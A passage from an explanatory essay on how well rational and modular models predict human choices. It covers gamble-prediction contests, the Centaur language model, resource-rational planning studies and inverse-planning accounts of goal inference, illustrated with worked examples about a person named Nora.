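*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a longer study by the same group, found the same advantages in a variety of environments. It also reports that modular learners coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased. It suggests that such benefits may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

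However, separate goals may not be necessary for these benefits. The modular learner gets four rewards at each step, which give it more information about what went right than one combined reward does. Several networks can also help when they all serve the same goal. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes groups of varied networks as a promising way for a learner to adapt to new tasks without forgetting old ones. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, learners whose parts specialised in different functions navigated better than learners with less specialised parts. Dulberg and colleagues could test whether separate goals matter by building a learner from four networks that all get the same combined reward. If it explored and recovered as well as the modular learner, separate goals wouldn't explain the modular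 learner's advantage.

The simulations are only an existence result for certain small worlds, so they don't show that any human has the same design. The cluster is also simpler than most accounts of inner conflict because its members never bargain or try to restrict one another.

Even simpler parts can produce behaviour that looks like inner conflict. In *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, three subagents each pull a simulated agent towards a different green circle, and a fourth pushes it away from a red one. Each pull fades when the agent reaches that circle and then slowly returns, so the agent keeps travelling between the circles. If the push away from the red circle is strong enough, the agent never reaches one of the green circles, although the subagent pulling it there is still active. An observer who saw only the agent's path could explain it with one utility function that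 depends on how recently the agent visited each circle.

An experimenter could look for Dulberg's pattern in real animals by keeping one need, such as salt, far above its normal level and checking whether the animals still manage their other needs. This behavior would fit the model with four selves, but it would also fit a unitary learner that squared each need's distance from its normal level and added the results.

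## How well rational models predict people

A model with one self and a model with four can often explain the same choices after the fact. Researchers can compare such models more strictly by having each one predict choices that were not used to build it. They have done this on a large scale for choices between gambles, including expected utility theory among the models.

### A contest between theories of choice

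*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a contest in which teams predicted how people would choose in 60 new problems. The teams could first study people's choices in 210 similar problems. The organisers received 20 models and published the choices in the new problems only after the deadline.

The organisers converted each model's average error into a number of people. A score of 10 means we would have to watch about 10 people choose before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model. The winner, which combined machine learning with a psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), scored 23.7. The runner-up, which was based heavily on BEAST and used no machine learning, scored 22.7. The only model that used no psychological theory scored 15.2 and came 16th.

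*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes BEAST as a model in which choices result from partly biased mental sampling, combined with sensitivity to average winnings. Suppose Nora can have $3 for certain or a 10% chance of $40. The gamble is worth $4 on average, so someone who maximised average winnings would take it. In a simplified version of BEAST, Nora imagines playing the gamble five times, then scores each option by adding its average imagined winnings to its true average. She has a 59% chance of imagining no wins. The gamble then scores 4 + 0 = 4 and the certain $3 scores 3 + 3 = 6, so she takes the $3. If she imagines even one win, the gamble scores at least 4 + 8 = 12, and she takes the gamble. She therefore turns down the gamble 59% of the time, even though she knows it is worth more on average.

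Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older theories on 48 problems in which people got no feedback. BEAST's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) was 10 percentage points. Cumulative prospect theory's error was 14 points when it allowed for random variation in people's choices, and 37 points when it didn't. Without random variation, a theory predicts that everyone will choose the same option, so its errors are large whenever people are divided. BEAST did better even though its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback, which should have put it at a disadvantage here. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* notes that variants of prospect theory had dominated this field, and suggests that contests can help researchers find better assumptions than their usual ones.

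### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They paid participants according to one randomly selected choice. They fitted each theory to about 9,000 of the pairs and tested it on the remaining 1,000 or so.

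Economists usually propose a formula for the utility of money and check how well it fits. Peterson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to find the utility function that made the expected utility formula best predict people's choices, while allowing for random errors. The theory's remaining mistakes therefore can't come from a badly chosen utility function. They then relaxed the theory's assumptions in steps and counted how often each version favoured the same gamble as most people.

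| Theory | What it allows | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function for money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Also any weighting of probabilities | 82.3% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything about one gamble can affect the value of the other | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions and two weightings, combined according to the pair | 84.2% |

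Expected utility theory with random errors correctly predicts which gamble most people choose in about four pairs out of five, and the best network is right in only about 34 more pairs per thousand. But this count ignores how far each prediction is from the actual share of people who chose the gamble. A model that predicts 95% will choose a gamble is counted as correct even if only 55% do. When Peterson and colleagues measured the average squared error, the largest improvement came from letting the value of each gamble depend on the other gamble.

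If the value of a gamble depends on what it is paired with, we can't predict choices by giving each gamble a fixed number, just as we couldn't with the slime mould's foods. But these results are averages over many people, and a group's choices can depend on the pairing even if each member has a fixed ranking, as with the votes of Nora's three parts. Peterson and colleagues partly answer this by reporting similar results for individual participants in a second dataset of 1,000 problems.

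The mixture of theories is almost as accurate as the unconstrained network and much easier to understand. It has one utility function that treats gains and losses alike and another that gives losses more weight. It also has one weighting that leaves probabilities unchanged and another that exaggerates small ones. Two networks set how much of each to use, based on both gambles. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts a fixed chance of choosing the worse gamble.

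This resembles the switching design in the 2019 forum post, since the situation determines which utility function has more influence. But the components are only ways of valuing money, and the model predicts choices equally well whether or not anything in the brain corresponds to them. The result also partly meets Meacham and Weisberg's demand that defenders of expected utility identify the choices for which its errors are small. Peterson and colleagues found that the classic theories fell furthest behind when one gamble was better in every outcome, and when people had to weigh a likely loss against great uncertainty.

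In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether these findings apply to other groups of people. They trained some models on laboratory choices and others on the choices Peterson and colleagues collected online, then tested each model on both sets of choices. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated from their results.

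| Model | Laboratory problems | Online problems |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| The same network with guessing and noise added | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Unconstrained network trained on online choices | 14.2 | 11.5 |

Each network did much worse on the kind of data it hadn't seen. The online participants' choices were closer to 50–50, even when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues took the network trained on the laboratory data and assumed that some online participants were guessing and the rest made random errors more often than the laboratory participants did. This accounted for more than half of the difference between the datasets.

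A model of "human choice" may partly describe how carefully people do paid tasks on a website. This also affects how we should judge expected utility theory, because a participant who clicks without reading violates the theory's predictions without showing much about what she wants.

### A language model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, extended this approach from gambles to psychology experiments in general. They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out in ordinary language. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from a description of the task and what the person has done so far.

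Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted new participants' behavior better than existing psychological models did. Its training data included other people in the same 160 experiments, so this result alone might show only that it had learned how people usually respond in them. They also report that it could predict choices when an experiment had a new cover story or a changed structure, or came from an entirely new domain, which is better evidence that it had learned something general about people.

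They also suggested that Centaur may help explain how the mind works, partly because its internal activity corresponded more closely to human brain activity after the extra training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating successful imitation of behaviour as a sign that a model shares people's mental mechanisms, and argues that we have to examine the training data carefully before drawing conclusions from the performance of a model like Centaur.

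Dennett's robots illustrate the first objection. Ruth and Sally both act like Mary, but only Ruth's internal processes are like Mary's. The second objection suggests an experiment. We could describe a familiar gambling task to Centaur and to a group of people, but tell them to lose as many points as possible. People who understood would reverse their usual choices. If Centaur still predicted the usual choices, it would have learned the typical answers to the task without using the goal in the instructions.

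Even a Centaur that passed every such test would not explain behavior in terms of beliefs and desires, as the theory of ideal agents does. Suppose it gave a 95% chance that Nora will move her money back on Saturday. Its prediction would come from billions of numbers, none of them labeled "wants a phone" or "thinks the car will last". We could change the description, for example by adding that her car has failed its inspection, and see how the prediction changed. We would learn more about her policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete policy doesn't determine a person's goals.

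A good predictor can still help improve a theory. If the predictor does much better than the theory at predicting choices in some task, people's departures from the theory in that task aren't just random errors. Peterson and colleagues used their unconstrained network this way to find where the classic theories failed, then built the mixture of theories to correct those failures.

### Charging for thought

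Another approach keeps the assumption that people optimise, but changes what they are optimising. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, two cognitive scientists, call it resource-rational analysis. As *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* explains, it derives models of people's mental strategies from the assumption that they make rational use of limited cognitive resources. This is a precise version of bounded rationality, the idea that people choose as well as limited time, memory and computation allow. Each way of thinking about a decision gets a score:

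score = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking

The model predicts that people will use the way of thinking with the highest score. If thinking uses no resources, the formula describes the ideal agent.

Suppose Nora has decided to buy one of two phones that are the same price. One would suit her better, and the difference is worth $40 to her, but she doesn't know which one it is. The longer she reads reviews, the more likely she is to pick the better phone. Every five minutes of reading takes $3 worth of her time and effort.

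| Minutes of reading | Chance of picking the better phone | Expected benefit | Cost of reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $20.00 | $0 | $20.00 |
| 5 | 70% | $28.00 | $3 | $25.00 |
| 10 | 80% | $32.00 | $6 | $26.00 |
| 15 | 85% | $34.00 | $9 | $25.00 |
| 20 | 87% | $34.80 | $12 | $22.80 |

She should stop reading after ten minutes, even though she will then buy the wrong phone one time in five. An observer who ignored the time reading takes would count those purchases as mistakes. The resource-rational model predicts that she will make them and how often.

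*Rational use of cognitive resources* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on planning. People's thoughts are hard to observe while they plan, so the researchers designed a task in which people had to click to get the information they would otherwise have to think about. Participants moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web with 16 hidden rewards, each equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Before moving, they could click on a spot to reveal its reward, but they then had to wait three seconds.

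Suppose a player has only two spots left to choose between, and one has turned out to hold 5 points. Clicking to reveal the other helps only if it holds 10, which would gain the player 5 points. The chance of that is one in four, so the click is worth 1.25 points, and the player should make it only if it costs less. If the first spot had held 10, the click would be worth nothing. Callaway and colleagues used a computer to extend this calculation to the whole web and find the best next click in every position and the best time to stop.

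The 95 participants in the first experiment earned 4.94 more points per round than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.92 fewer than the best possible strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks. They used 81.5% of their clicks to explore further along whichever path looked best so far, compared with 51.7% for random clicking and between 74.6% and 100% for the optimal model, depending on the cost of a click. The optimal model best predicted the behavior of 45 participants, simple rules for following the best-looking path best predicted 41, and other models best predicted the remaining nine.

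The second experiment varied where the large gains and losses could be. When these were always at the first stop on each path, it was best to check all the first stops. When they were always at the last stop, it was best to follow one path to its end before looking at another. Participants changed their strategies to suit, so a single simple rule would not describe them well. In seven of the study's eight environments, the optimal model predicted people's behavior better than flexible combinations of simple rules did.

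People also departed from the optimal model in a consistent way. In the third experiment, they could reveal the spots in any order. When large rewards could be anywhere, 92.4% of their clicks followed a path forwards from a spot they had already seen, compared with 75.5% of the model's. People seem to prefer thinking about events in the order they would happen.

These are good results for a theory based on optimisation, but they come from small, artificial worlds in which people could see everything they had already learned. Remembering a plan may be much harder than clicking through one. Callaway and colleagues also accept that they can't explain how people find such good strategies. The complete problem of where to click has more than four billion possible states, and nobody solves it while playing, so the participants are as-if agents.

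### Whether costs can explain anything

One objection is that a researcher who can choose the cost of thinking can make any behaviour look optimal. When Nora chooses a phone, reading for ten minutes is best if five minutes of reading costs between $2 and $4, reading for five minutes is best if it costs between $4 and $8, and picking a phone without reading is best if it costs more than $8. Every row of the table is the best choice at some cost, so watching Nora make this one decision can't refute the theory.

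A second decision can test the theory. Suppose Nora reads for ten minutes, so the cost must be between $2 and $4. She later chooses between two laptops, one worth $80 more to her than the other, and reading reviews improves her chances of picking the better one at the same rate as before. At any cost in that range, her best choice is to read for 15 minutes. If she reads for five, the theory is wrong or the cost has changed.

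To answer this objection, researchers should set the costs in one situation and use them in another, or at least use the same simple kind of cost everywhere. The optimal model of Callaway and colleagues has one main adjustable number, the cost of a click, whereas the simple rules they tested have three to nine. They also judged every model on rounds that they hadn't used to fit it. If they had set a different cost for every click in every situation, they could have fitted any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann could with an unrestricted planner.

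The preference for thinking forwards is a harder case. Callaway and colleagues added it to their model after the model failed without it, which is what critics expect supporters of the theory to do. But they also ran a fourth experiment, in which people planned a road trip and looked up hotel prices by typing the names of cities. If thinking out of order takes extra effort, people should still do it when there is enough to gain. Participants did so in only 7.2% of their searches, and were more likely to when its value under the model was higher. A rigid habit of thinking forwards wouldn't produce this pattern.

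It would be easy to explain Nora's Saturdays badly in this way, by saying that remembering her car while she is in a shop takes so much effort that buying the phone is optimal. We could test this by making it easier to remember, for example with a text message that shows the price of a repair. If she reads it and buys the phone anyway, we need another explanation.

### How people predict each other

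Ordinary people also predict one another's behaviour, and some psychologists think they do it with something like a rational model. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), *Action understanding as inverse planning*, the observer assumes that a person plans fairly well and works backwards from actions to goals:

P(goal, given the actions) ∝ P(actions, given the goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right comes from a model of a planner who usually takes short routes but sometimes errs, and the second is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

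Suppose a small circle is moving through a maze towards either A or B. A wall in its way has a gap that leads straight to B, but the circle goes round the wall. If a circle heading for A would do this 80% of the time, and one heading for B 40% of the time, then A is twice as likely as B. If the wall had no gap, the circle would have to go round it either way, and we would learn nothing about its goal. The participants reasoned similarly. In one case, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B after the circle went round a wall with such a gap.

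Baker and colleagues showed people animations of this kind and told them that the circles were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, 16 people guessed an alien's goal partway along its path. In the second, another 16 saw the whole path and guessed what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal from several starting points and predicted its route from a new one. The researchers correlated people's average answers with those of four models. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's answers rose and fell exactly in line with people's.

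| What the model assumes | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that sometimes changes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the last move was towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

These correlations are very high, but in the first experiment the last model, which uses only the latest move, does almost as well as the best one. Their predictions differ mainly when the circle's last move fits two goals and its earlier path favours one. In those cases people used the earlier path, as the planning models do. No single model fits people's judgements best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people work out which kind of goal suits the situation, and calculated that an ideal observer of the same animations would favour the same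 kind of goal as people did in each experiment.

The planner in these models makes random errors, but people make more systematic mistakes, such as locking themselves out of the house. In 2021 Arwa Alanqary and colleagues extended the approach to agents that may plan only part of the way ahead, confuse one goal with a similar one, or carry out an action wrongly. On a puzzle about gems behind locked doors and another about stacking blocks, the extended model matched people's guesses about goals better than the alternatives they tried. This fits Stich's observation that we easily understand someone who wants one thing and does another by mistake.

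The correlations in these experiments measure how well a model predicts observers' judgments, so they don't show that people are rational planners. The circles in the mazes weren't agents, since the experimenters had drawn their paths. The correlations would be just as high if real people never took the shortest route. Baker and colleagues similarly note that people's mental models of physics can be simpler than the world. For example, many people expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. A theory in which balls do this would predict those people's answers well but would be wrong about how real balls move.

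The experiments precisely describe some of the assumptions people share when they attribute goals to each other. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a machine would need such assumptions to infer what anyone wants. A machine that used them would probably reach the same conclusions about Nora as her friends, but it would also repeat any mistakes they make.

Testing whether the assumptions are true requires recording what people do. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how observers plan their own routes and using this to predict how they interpret other people's routes. If the predictions were correct, observers might be judging others by likeness to themselves, as Stich proposed. The same recordings would show how often people take the shortest route.
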